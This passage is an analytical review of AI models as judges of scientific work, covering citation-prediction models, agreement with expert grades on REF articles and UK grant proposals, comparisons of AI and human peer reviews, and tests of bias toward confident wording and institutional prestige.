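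Transfer between fields is similarly ambiguous. When Tong and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model only on computer science pairs, it scored 81.8% across all fields, compared with 81.5% for the same model trained on every field. The model trained only on computer science reached 87.3% in mathematics. Good research may look alike everywhere, or the judge may have mostly learned signs of a wide audience that are the same in any field, such as a method that many people could use.

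In one control, both papers in a pair were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subject category and quarter of the year. In another, the abstracts were close in meaning, according to a program that turns texts into lists of numbers and compares them. Training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points across these tests, so the judge is probably not just recognising a famous laboratory or a popular broad topic. But papers linked to the same professor can still have different co-authors, and some papers use more fashionable methods than others on the same topic. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the controls can't remove every bias in citations.

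One published example shows the judge choosing correctly between two AI papers, one on a training algorithm and one on generating training data. Its written reasoning considers the topic, practical relevance and citation momentum, and concludes that optimisation algorithms are more enduring than data methods in a fast-moving field. Those are sensible reasons to expect citations, but they would apply equally if the algorithm paper had a fatal error in its experiments. A model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of how it reached an answer, but here it fits the question in the prompt.

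Zhu and colleagues tested the relationship between kinds of impact more broadly with SciImpact, a benchmark of 215,928 pairs across 19 fields and seven measures of impact: citations, awards, patents, media mentions, and the popularity of a project's code, datasets and AI models. The two papers in each citation pair come from the same field and year and have at least 10 citations each, and one has at least twice as many as the other. A small model that Zhu and colleagues had trained on the benchmark did best on these pairs, scoring 69.9%. They showed each pair in only one order, so guessing would score 50%.

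That is much lower than Scientific Judge's 82.7%, and the scoring rule can't explain the difference, since requiring the right answer in both orders can only lower a score. The tests differ in other ways. Zhu and colleagues allow a pair with 20 and 10 citations, while Tong and colleagues require a gap of at least 32. Zhu and colleagues also include the humanities and social sciences, use only papers from leading venues, and leave out publication dates. Neither number is a general measure of how predictable citations are.

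The same small model scored higher on awards (83.7%) and media mentions (72.0%) than on citations, and lower on patents (64.0%). If a single quality, merit, determined all seven measures, we might expect more even results, although differences in noise could also produce this pattern. A model trained on all seven measures had an average accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 63.2% for models trained on one measure each. Zhu and colleagues think the measures carry complementary information, but the combined model was also trained on several times as many examples, which could explain some of the gain.

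High accuracy in predicting awards can also come from recognition rather than foresight. On pairs that set a Nobel-winning paper against another paper by the same scientist, trained models were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 74.8% for best-paper awards. Zhu and colleagues point out that the models' training data probably includes a great deal about Nobel-winning discoveries, and they warn that their benchmark is not purely a test of forecasting. Citation accuracy, however, was about the same for papers from 2001 to 2005 as for papers from 2016 to 2020, so memory of famous old papers is probably not the main factor in predicting citations.

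A more direct test would use pairs in which popularity does not match merit, such as two psychology papers with equal citation counts where only one result had replicated. A judge that had learned about soundness would pick the replicated one more than half the time. Tong and colleagues report no test of this kind. On the evidence so far, Scientific Judge predicts what a community will take up, so it is probably a weak measure of soundness, as citations are.

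### Age, field and surface cues

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object to how Tong and colleagues use citations. Each pair records only which paper was cited more, so 40 citations against 8 counts the same as 4,000 against 8. The two papers also usually pursue different goals, so a judge can pick the more-cited one from surface cues, such as a popular topic or the phrasing of the results, without considering which idea is the better way to reach a goal.

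Kale and colleagues built a reward model that they hoped would avoid this. They wanted it for training an idea generator, so it had to score ideas that nobody had tried yet. A language model read about 100,000 computer science papers and wrote two short texts for each, one stating the research goal and the other describing the proposed idea. It left out the results. Kale and colleagues then divided each paper's citations by its age in years and sorted the papers into five classes:

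| Class | Citations per year |
|---|---|
| Zero or very low | up to 0.32 |
| Low | 0.32 to 5 |
| Medium | 5 to 15 |
| High | 15 to 40 |
| Very high | 40 or more |

Their reward model takes a goal and an idea and predicts the class. It was right for 48.0% of the test papers, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5, an older general model, and about 20% expected from guessing. It was within one class of the right answer 90.6% of the time, though answering "medium" for every paper would achieve 62%. The rank correlation between predicted and actual classes was 0.76, so the model had learned a good deal about which ideas collect citations.

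Leaving out the results is an improvement, since a judge can no longer reward an abstract for boastful claims about them. Including the goal helps less. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the model doesn't learn from several ideas with the same goal, and the goal also reveals the topic. A paper whose goal is to make chatbots more accurate belongs to a larger and busier field than one about the logic of databases, whatever idea it proposes. A useful check would be to measure how much of the accuracy remains when the model reads only the goal.

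Kale and colleagues' labels adjust for a paper's age but not for its field. The cut-offs are the same for every paper tagged as computer science, including papers that overlap with other disciplines. A theory paper with 4 citations a year counts as low, and a paper on language models with 20 counts as high, even if each is average for its specialty. Tong and colleagues handle this better because they pair papers only within a narrow category. A judge can therefore learn a specialty's popularity more easily from Kale and colleagues' labels than from these pairs, which Kale and colleagues criticise. They do list field norms among the limitations of citations as a proxy.

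Even the adjustment for age is rough, because citations don't arrive at a steady rate. A paper might collect 100 citations in its first four years and 20 more over the next twelve. It would count as high at age 4, with 25 citations a year, but as medium at age 16, with 7.5 a year, even though its content hadn't changed.

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, adjust for neither age nor field in their main version. ReviewGuard is meant to help editors notice papers that reviewers have undervalued. It first learns to write reviews and ratings from 16,861 AI papers and their human reviews. It then trains on 5,567 accepted papers with a reward for ratings that match later citations. The target rating is the citation count divided by 5, up to a maximum of 10. For a rating *r* and a target *ĉ*, the reward is

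*R* = 10 − 1.8|*r* − *ĉ*|,

plus a bonus of 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the rating is at least 7. A paper with 20 citations has a target of 4, so a rating of 4 earns the full 10 points and a rating of 6 earns 6.4. The target is the same whether those 20 citations came in one year or seven, and whether they made the paper a landmark in learning theory or a minor entry in computer vision. Rasool and colleagues admit that, because citation practices differ so much between subfields, their reward "may partially reflect popularity".

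To see how much difference this made, they compared the ratings with each paper's citation rank among papers from the same year and broad research area. The test set was 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. ReviewGuard's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.612 with raw citations and 0.623 with the adjusted ranks. Retraining it on adjusted citations raised the correlation with adjusted ranks only slightly, to 0.641. So differences between broad areas do not explain most of its success. But there were only five areas, and one covered all work on language, including large language models, so fashions within an area could still matter a great deal.

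The paper's most prominent figure is a correlation of 0.776, compared with 0.492 for the original human ratings. It comes from the 1,000 papers in the test set that turned out to have the most citations. An editor can't select those papers in advance, so the correlation of 0.612 across all 2,365 papers is more relevant. Rasool and colleagues also report 0.79 on a random fifth of the 2,365, which is hard to reconcile with 0.612 because a random sample that large should give a result close to that for the whole set. The human comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the reviewers were rating an earlier version and nobody had asked them to predict citations.

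Another of their tests is more informative about merit. When they gave ReviewGuard only the title and abstract, the correlation on the 1,000 papers fell from 0.776 to 0.741. The body text they removed had already been cut short, but this is still a very small loss. Almost everything ReviewGuard needs to predict citations is in the title and abstract, where authors describe their work, rather than in the body, where a reader could start to check it.

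Editors could reasonably use such a system as Rasool and colleagues intend, as an optional flag that prompts them to look at a paper again. Human reviewers gave a rating of 7 or more to only 1.4% of the 211 most-cited papers in the test set. ReviewGuard gave one to 9.5%, so it still missed about nine in ten. In a smaller test on 91 rejected papers, 20 later became highly cited. Three of the nine papers ReviewGuard rated highest were among those 20, compared with an average of two for nine papers picked at random.

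### Close pairs and late recognition

The four projects report their accuracy in ways that are not directly comparable:

| Source | How it adjusts citations | Main result | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Pairs from the same category and period | 82.7% right in both orders | 25% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Pairs from the same field and year | 69.9% right in one order | 50% |
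| Kale and colleagues | Divides by age | 48.0% right among five classes | About 20% |
| Rasool and colleagues | None in the main version | Rank correlation of 0.61 | 0 |

Together, these studies show that a model can use a paper's title and abstract to help predict how much other researchers will cite it, without knowing who wrote it. This holds within a field, for papers too new for the model to have read about, and for small models that anyone can download. A funder who wanted to know which proposals would lead to widely cited papers would do better using such a judge than guessing.

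But the funder's hardest decisions are the close ones, and the tests mostly leave those out. For their main test, Tong and colleagues used only pairs of papers whose citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count. That rule excluded 300 citations against 200, and also 40 against 20. The funder mainly needs help deciding which of its 1,000 proposals gets the fortieth and last grant, and the candidates for that place will be nearly level.

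A judge's accuracy can fall quickly as the gap between two items narrows. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve and it picks the better item 83% of the time when the two are a certain distance apart. At half that distance it would be right about 68% of the time, and at a quarter about 59%. Real judges may not follow this curve exactly, but 83% accuracy on pairs that are far apart is no reason to expect the same accuracy near the cut-off.

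When successes are rare, a moderately accurate judge will also be wrong about most of what it flags. Kale and colleagues put nearly equal numbers of papers in each class, so 17% of their test papers were in the very high class, a much larger share than in a normal pool. Suppose 10 of the funder's 1,000 proposals would lead to such a paper, and a judge flagged 6 of those 10 along with 5% of the other 990. It would flag about 56 proposals and be wrong about 50 of them. The error rates in this example are invented.

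Late-recognised work is an even harder case, because all four projects label papers by the citations they had when the developers collected the data. A paper whose importance will be recognised only in 2040 is therefore a negative example in the training data, as Mendel's would have been in 1886. Wang and colleagues found that early citations correlate with long-term citations for most papers, but not for those that end up with the most citations. These exceptions include many of the papers a funder would most like to find.

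A judge that reads text has one advantage over the older methods. Wang, Song and Barabási's model needed early citations, so it could not predict the later success of a paper that received none early on. A language model could in principle identify valuable work from a neglected abstract, especially if its developers trained it on papers old enough for late recognition to have occurred. Tong and colleagues suggest modelling how citations develop over time, which could help with this.

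A high average accuracy can't show whether a judge can identify good papers that the field recognised late. If one pair in a hundred involves such a paper, a judge could get every one of those pairs wrong and still score 99%. Developers would have to test these papers separately, using a model trained on nothing written after the papers came out. Otherwise, a judge given Erdős and Rényi's abstract would rely on what it had learned in training about the paper's later fame.

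## How far AI scores agree with expert judgement

An AI judge could rank research as experts do, write useful reviews or detect merit without doing the other two, though discussions of AI judges often treat these as one ability. A judge might rank our funder's 1,000 proposals much as a panel would, because both score confident writing highly, yet give applicants no useful feedback. Another might point out every missing control group and still give all 1,000 proposals a 5. There is good evidence that AI judges agree with experts to some extent and that recent models write reviews that readers prefer to human ones, but it is much less clear whether they detect merit.

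### Ranking journal articles

The largest tests of ranking use the REF, the UK research assessment. For *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations*, Thelwall (2025) had two 2024 OpenAI models, ChatGPT 4o and the cheaper ChatGPT 4o-mini, score 107,212 articles that universities had submitted to the 2021 REF. He gave the models each article's title and abstract, along with the REF's definitions of originality, significance and rigour. The models returned a short report and a score of one to four stars.

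Each model scored every article five times, and Thelwall averaged the scores, as in the grant study described earlier. Averaging removes only random error, so if a model consistently undervalues theoretical work, its average scores will too. The mix of scores also hints at how certain the model is. Thelwall and Yang tried to measure this certainty more directly in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, a similar study of 96,800 REF articles. Using the model's internal probability for each score improved the ranking a little, but asking the model to state those probabilities as percentages made the ranking substantially worse.

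The REF's organisers deleted the grades of individual articles, so Thelwall instead gave each article the average grade of all the journal articles from its department. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2026) gives the example of a department that received four stars for 90% of its work and three stars for the rest. Every article from that department counts as 3.9, including those that the experts gave three stars.

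ChatGPT 4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with this benchmark across all articles, and ChatGPT 4o-mini did almost as well. The correlation was positive in all 34 fields except Classics, and statistically significant in 31. ChatGPT 4o matched the benchmark better than early citations did in 26 fields. It was still ahead in 21 fields when Thelwall used citations from December 2024, by which time almost every article had been out for at least four years. The model had a statistically clear advantage in nine fields, including psychology and biology, while citations had one only in physics. This is a point in favour of AI judges, because a model can score an article on the day it appears.

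The gap looks larger when all the fields are pooled, with correlations of 0.42 for the model and 0.22 for early citations, but pooling is unfair to citations, so the field-by-field results are safer. Thelwall's citation measure adjusts for differences between fields, while the model's scores can still reflect them. If physics departments had higher average grades than education departments, and the model also gave physics abstracts higher scores, the pooled correlation would rise even if its scores did not separate good physics from bad.

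Departmental averages cause two further problems, which work in opposite directions. The first is that they weaken the correlation, because articles from one department vary in quality. Even a judge that reproduced every expert grade exactly would match the averages imperfectly. Thelwall had seen the individual grades before they were deleted, so he could calculate the correlation such a judge would get in each field.

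Departmental averages can also make a judge look better than it is. If a top economics department mostly built mathematical models and a weaker one mostly wrote histories of economic thought, a judge that gave higher scores to papers with equations would match the averages well, even if it couldn't tell a good model from a bad one. This probably happened at least once, because in one field ChatGPT's correlation was above the ceiling. Thelwall suggests that ChatGPT may be better at assessing departments than individual articles. The departmental results are also public, so ChatGPT could have learned them in training. Thelwall thinks this unlikely, since it would have had to connect a spreadsheet of articles with scores on a separate website.

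Tests with a score for each article avoid the departmental problem, but they are smaller. In one, ChatGPT's scores, averaged over 30 attempts, correlated at 0.66 with private quality scores for 51 papers by a single author. Thelwall and Mohammadi used 2,780 articles from six health and life science fields, and Thelwall scored each one himself as a second benchmark. Several downloadable models did about as well as ChatGPT 4o-mini, and models that reason step by step had no clear advantage. However, the second benchmark relies on the judgement of one person who is not an expert in any of the six fields.

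Models have agreed with experts more closely when given a short summary of the work than when given the full text. Thelwall used titles and abstracts partly because earlier work had found that full texts gave worse results. Thelwall and colleagues report the same pattern from Sandström and Thelwall's study of 142 Swedish fellowship proposals from 1994, where the best model's correlation with expert scores was 0.33 using titles and summaries and 0.24 using full texts. A judge of soundness should do better with the full text, because it contains the methods and data. Thelwall concludes that ChatGPT is guessing at quality from the abstract rather than measuring it. A less damaging explanation is that these fairly weak models handled long documents badly. If so, stronger models should do better with full texts.

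### Ranking grant proposals

For their September 2026 study of 2,267 UK grant proposals, Thelwall and colleagues had scores for each proposal, so they did not need departmental averages. The best model had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score. Members of the funding panels also score the shortlisted proposals before they meet to decide which to fund, and the model's correlation with their average was only 0.17.

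The proposals came from four funding calls, two run by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and two by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). The table compares individuals with individuals, which is fairer than comparing the model with an average.

| Call | Model and one reviewer | Two reviewers | Model and one panel member | Two panel members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
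| EPSRC 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC 1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC 2 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

These correlations are low partly because individual scores are noisy. Under standard assumptions about measurement error, if two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, each reviewer's scores correlate with their shared opinion at √0.24, or about 0.49. The model's average correlation of 0.19 with one reviewer then implies a correlation of just under 0.4 with that shared opinion, so the model is a slightly worse guide to it than a single reviewer is. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the model might replace one reviewer at the first stage, or help identify the weakest proposals.

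The model was much further behind the panel members, whose scores correlated with each other at 0.38 on average. But the panel members had all read the same reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which would make them agree more than if they had judged independently. They also scored only proposals that the reviewers had already rated well, and such a narrow range tends to lower the correlation between the model's scores and theirs.

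The models were also weak by current standards. UKRI kept the proposals in a secure system without internet access, so Thelwall and colleagues could use only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline. The best was Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized Google model released in March 2025. The smallest version of Gemma did substantially worse, so a much larger model might agree more closely with the reviewers. But ChatGPT 4o was only slightly better than its smaller version on the REF articles, and the two reasoning models in the grant study did worse than Gemma 3 27B.

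As the high scores in the grant study showed, a judge can rank work in roughly the right order without showing where the cut-off should be. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* compares initial recommendations on 300 ophthalmology manuscripts. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. If our funder needed to drop 300 proposals, such a judge might reject only 20. Other AI reviewers are too strict. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), which covers 20 submissions in computer architecture, a panel of AI reviewers did not predict acceptance but tended to rank accepted drafts above rejected ones.

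### Writing reviews

AI systems have done much better at writing reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI with human reviewers working in good conditions rather than with rushed volunteers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on drafts before journal submission. Experts in the field choose the reviewers, who are paid well to read an anonymised manuscript and write at least one and a half to two pages of suggestions. The service tells reviewers not to focus on whether the paper is good enough for a particular journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

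King and Worthington took every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 papers with 134 human reviews. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. For the "matched" review, it had only the manuscript and the guidelines that human reviewers receive. For the "tuned" review, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review.

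OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared each human review with the AI review of the same paper, first overall and then in up to seven areas, such as methods, weaknesses and sources. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that GPT-5.5 made each comparison twice, with the order of the reviews swapped, and that a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. The tuned AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, GPT-5.5's choice depended on the order. When King and Worthington repeated the comparison with the manuscript included, the human reviews still won none.

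A language model may simply favour text by other language models, so King and Worthington also asked three former journal editors to judge ten pairs of reviews each, without telling them which reviews were by AI. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. They had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge which review seemed more useful but not which was more accurate.

The editors agreed with GPT-5.5 87% of the time and with each other only 80% of the time, but this is less striking than a Chinese news report, Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), suggests. GPT-5.5 almost always chose the AI review, and the editors favoured the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%), so a judge that always chose the AI review without reading anything would have agreed with them just as often.

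Some of the AI's lead comes from commenting on more areas of each paper. Sina reports that comments on figures and tables scored an average of 7.57 out of 10 for the AI and 2.95 for the humans, many of whom did not mention the figures. GPT-5.5 decided which areas applied from the paper alone, so a human reviewer who left out the figures because nothing was wrong with them would probably have lost that area. Web search also helped the AI, which won every comparison on sources with it but only 62% without it.

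Review length may also distort these comparisons. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that a GPT model raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for human reviewers. The GPT reviews covered more of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, but after an adjustment for length they covered only about as many as a human review did. Length does not seem to explain the result in King and Worthington's data. The AI won all 44 pairs in which the reviews were similar in length. It also won every pair after Claude had rewritten the human reviews in an AI style without changing their arguments.

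King and Worthington also checked the reviews for false statements about the papers. They had a model split each review into separate claims and compare these with the manuscript. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, for example if a reviewer said a paper had no robustness checks but section 5 described them. The model marked the claim wrong in 152 of 956 assessments of human claims (15.9%) and 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%). About 64% of the human reviews and 37% of the AI reviews contained at least one such error. People rechecked 90 of the verdicts and agreed with 87. The other three had wrongly counted against the AI.

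The audit is the strongest part of the study because it checks the reviews against evidence rather than reader preference. It used the matched reviews, so the AI had no help from web search. But it counts only false statements, so it would not catch a review that describes the paper perfectly but misses the flaw that invalidates it.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, accepts that language models are excellent at reviewing papers and uses them on his own drafts. He also relays criticisms that almost all the papers in King and Worthington's study were quantitative, that a language model had come up with the areas of comparison, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, a conflict of interest that he and Worthington disclosed, though a human reviewing service has little to gain from the result.

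The study did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI reviews, or what would happen if a whole field relied on them. It also did not examine selection, which is the decision our funder has to make. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, thinks the results support using AI to help authors improve their papers, but that an accountable person should decide which papers a journal publishes.

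Two other comparisons from 2026 point in opposite directions. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared ChatGPT's reviews with human reviews of 119 manuscripts at the journal *BMJ Open*. The human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points, according to King and Worthington's summary, and Rajakumar and colleagues concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement. *AI as a peer reviewer*, by Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, used 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. Two editors who did not know which reviews were by AI rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria. AI's worse result at *BMJ Open* is hard to explain by better human reviewers, because AI had its clearest advantage over rapidPeer's well-paid experts. Differences in the models, the prompts or the definition of a good review are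 more likely explanations.

Zancanaro and colleagues argue that a review's agreement with the editor's final decision matters most. That test favours the human reviews, since editors normally read them before deciding.

Judging a review point by point is a stricter test of an AI reviewer than asking for an overall impression. In Carnegie Mellon's CMU Paper Reviewer project, expert scientists assessed each criticism. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. By comparison, if each paper had three human reviewers, a fourth of equal ability would come first only about a quarter of the time, ignoring ties.

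The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate social science research and publishes their reports, so AI and human reviews of the same papers can be compared on both ratings and written criticism. In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) set out to have GPT-5 Pro evaluate 59 papers under the same criteria as the human experts. The AI evaluations missed some of the experts' criticisms and raised generic issues, and their ratings were bunched towards the middle of the scale. The team therefore recommends AI as a supplement to human evaluation. However, another language model measured the overlap with the experts' criticisms, and each AI evaluation was a single attempt, without the averaging that helped in Thelwall's studies. The project's paper, *Just Ask the Model*, also mentions halo effects, in which a good impression on one criterion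 raises the scores on the others. A judge with a strong halo effect can't give separate information about soundness, originality and importance, even if it reports a score for each.

### Agreement and merit

A correlation close to the 0.26 that the best model achieved on UK grants is possible without any ability to detect merit. Suppose that polished writing accounts for a tenth of the variation in experts' average scores, so that polish correlates with those scores at √0.1, or about 0.32. If an AI judge's scores correlated with polish at 0.8 and otherwise had nothing in common with the experts' scores, the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.32 × 0.8, or about 0.25. The one-tenth and the 0.8 are invented for illustration.

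A better judge can also agree less with the experts. If polish still accounts for a tenth of the variation in expert scores, merit for three tenths and noise for the rest, a judge that measured merit perfectly would correlate with the experts at √0.3, or about 0.55. One that copied the experts' mixture of merit and polish would reach √0.4, or about 0.63. A developer who chose the judge that agreed more with the experts would therefore pick the one biased towards polish.

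Experts make errors that a good AI judge should not copy. Thelwall and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers are harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, which gives an advantage to proposals that no specialist reads. An AI judge without this bias would be right to disagree with the reviewers. King and Worthington's audit suggests that some disagreement between human and AI reviewers comes from people misreading the paper. But an AI judge can also disagree because it is missing something. Thelwall and colleagues expect human experts to be more open than AI to proposals on an emerging problem, such as a new virus.

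Researchers can test whether a judge responds to the science by planting an error that undermines a sound paper's conclusion and leaving the style alone. The score should fall if the judge detects soundness, but not if it relies on presentation. Kadi and Aslaner (2024), in *Exploring ChatGPT's abilities in medical article writing and peer review*, tried a small version of this in 2023 with 15 published short articles. ChatGPT did not recognise major inconsistencies in articles whose content had changed significantly. The model is long out of date, but the method is still useful.

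Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, however, and they can't show whether a judge shares the experts' mistakes. Testing that requires cases where the experts turn out to be wrong. Researchers could take 200 pairs of studies that other teams are about to repeat, and ask both a panel of experts and the AI judge which study in each pair is more likely to replicate. The judge could not have learned the answers in training, because nobody would know them yet. Suppose the experts and the judge each get 130 pairs right. If the judge's errors were unrelated to the experts', it would be right on about 45 of the 70 pairs that the experts got wrong. If it relied on the same shortcuts as the experts, it might be right on only 15 of them.

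Some of those 70 pairs would be hard for anyone, so a low score would not prove that the judge had copied the experts. A fairer test would compare the judge with a second, independent panel on the same pairs. If the panel got 25 right and the judge got 40, the judge would be detecting something that experts miss. If the judge got only 10, it would be repeating the first panel's mistakes more often than other experts do.

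This test covers only soundness. To test the AI judge on grants, a funder would also have to support some proposals that its experts rejected but the judge ranked highly. Otherwise, no one could find out whether the experts or the judge was right about them.

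## What AI judges reward besides content

Researchers can test directly whether a judge rewards a surface feature. They prepare two versions of a paper that differ only in that feature, with the same methods, data and results, and have the judge score each version separately. They repeat this for many papers and average the differences:

Δ = (1/*n*) Σ (*s*(*a*ᵢ) − *s*(*b*ᵢ)),

where *s*(*a*ᵢ) and *s*(*b*ᵢ) are the scores of the two versions of paper *i*. If the judge responds only to the science, Δ should be close to zero.

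AI judges often give the same text a different score on a second attempt, so testing an edit on one paper is not enough to show that it raises scores. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had a model score 984 papers twice, without changing them. The second score was higher for 27% of the papers and lower for 28%. Anyone who had edited the papers between the two scorings and counted only the gains would have wrongly credited the edits with improving more than a quarter of them.

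A correlation between style and scores does not show that an AI judge rewards the style itself. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two models score 73,489 journal articles. For one model, the word "we" appeared in 55.5% of the titles and abstracts in the higher-scoring half and 39.1% of those in the lower-scoring half. The model may favour the first person, but successful research groups may also use it more, and the REF assessors' scores showed the same association. Scoring the same abstracts with and without "we" would help to separate the two explanations.

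Clear writing is a borderline case. Rewriting a tangled description of an experiment so that a reader can follow it doesn't change the science, so by this test clarity is a surface feature. But a reader has to understand how a study was done to tell whether it is sound, so a clear paper gives a judge better grounds for a high score. A journal also has reason to reward clarity for its readers' sake, though a funder has less, since it is paying for the research and not the proposal. The fault lies in scoring smoother prose higher when it gives a reader nothing more to check, and experiments rarely separate this from a reasonable response to clarity.

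### Confident wording and fluent English

*Style over Substance* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) is the most careful test of style. It used 504 submissions to the ICLR 2026 conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. A language model rewrote each paper in a confident style, with more boosters such as "clearly", and in a cautious style, with more hedges such as "may" and "appears". Six other models then reviewed the versions one at a time and rated each from 1 to 10.

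| Reviewing model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Same score | Average scores (confident, cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.6, 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.6, 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4.7, 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 7.2, 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 8.0, 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 6.1, 5.3 |

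All six models favoured the confident versions more often than the cautious ones, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7 times as often for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average differences in score were small but could change decisions. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%. Such reversals were unusually common for Claude Sonnet 4.6 because its average scores for the two versions lay on either side of the threshold.

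Comparing the confident and cautious versions overstates what an ordinary author could gain by sounding more certain. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6, so most of the difference came from adding far more caution than these authors normally use. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. Macharla Vasu and colleagues then changed hedges and boosters separately for three of the models. Adding hedges to a confident paper lowered its score with all three, while removing boosters had a smaller effect that was significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

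A hedge may also be more than style. "The drug reduced deaths" and "the drug may have reduced deaths" are different claims, and the evidence may support only one of them. The rewriting model had instructions to keep every claim's scope and evidence unchanged, and automated checks suggest that it mostly did. The cautious versions scored lowest on a check of factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1, but this rose to 0.935 when the hedges were removed from the comparison. Authors know things about their data that readers don't, so a judge has some reason to take their doubts seriously. But a funder that used such a judge would penalise applicants for being candid about uncertainty, and no one could tell this from the score.

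Fluency had almost no effect. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also produced versions with the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native and of non-native English writers. The models favoured the native-style versions 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the others, and none of these differences was statistically significant. To check that the versions differed enough for a bias to show, the researchers told three of the models to give substantial weight to style. Those models then favoured the native-style versions 2.2 to 6.8 times as often. But all the versions were grammatical, so the result doesn't cover papers with language errors.

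Human reviewers may be less fair than AI judges to people who write non-native English. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from a 2020 experiment that reviewers rated the same abstracts lower when the English seemed non-native. If that holds up, replacing some human reviews with AI ones could help applicants who write in a second language, provided they also write confidently. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a confident non-native version and a cautious native version of the same paper, it gave the confident version the higher score for 24% of papers and the cautious version the higher score for only 4%.

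Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident wording, measured by how often it favoured each version, even though its scores best matched those of human reviewers. Its agreement with them was 0.882 on the study's measure, compared with 0.835 between human reviewers. This is an actual example of the risk, described earlier, of choosing a judge by agreement alone.

### Names and institutions

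In *Prestige over merit*, first posted in September 2025, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a method from hiring research, in which employers receive identical applications under different names. They took ten recent articles from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal, and attributed each to one of 40 invented authors at one of four real universities. Two were prestigious (Harvard and Stanford) and two less so (Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, assessed every combination 50 times on each of five questions that an editor or reviewer might answer. Including a blinded control, it gave 402,500 responses.

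The model scored authors at the less prestigious universities about 1.0% lower when it acted as editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as reviewer. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2% for these authors, a barely statistically significant difference. The average effects of gender and race were 0.3% or less on every outcome. Women did worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at the prestigious ones, by 0.6% in the reviewer's score and 1.6 percentage points in recommendations to reject. This was one of the few detailed comparisons that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

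A 1% penalty can matter when scores are close together. In the engineering grant call described earlier, it would be about 0.047 points, or a sixth of the standard deviation of the best model's scores. If the scores followed a bell curve and our funder accepted the top 4%, the penalty would reduce an applicant's chance of funding from 4% to about 2.8%. This is only an illustration, since it applies a penalty measured with one model on published papers to another model's scores for proposals.

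Howell and colleagues describe the penalty as bias because the text was identical regardless of affiliation. Since readers can't verify a paper's data, they might reasonably trust some laboratories more than others. But a funder that asked for an assessment of the proposal would partly get an assessment of the university.

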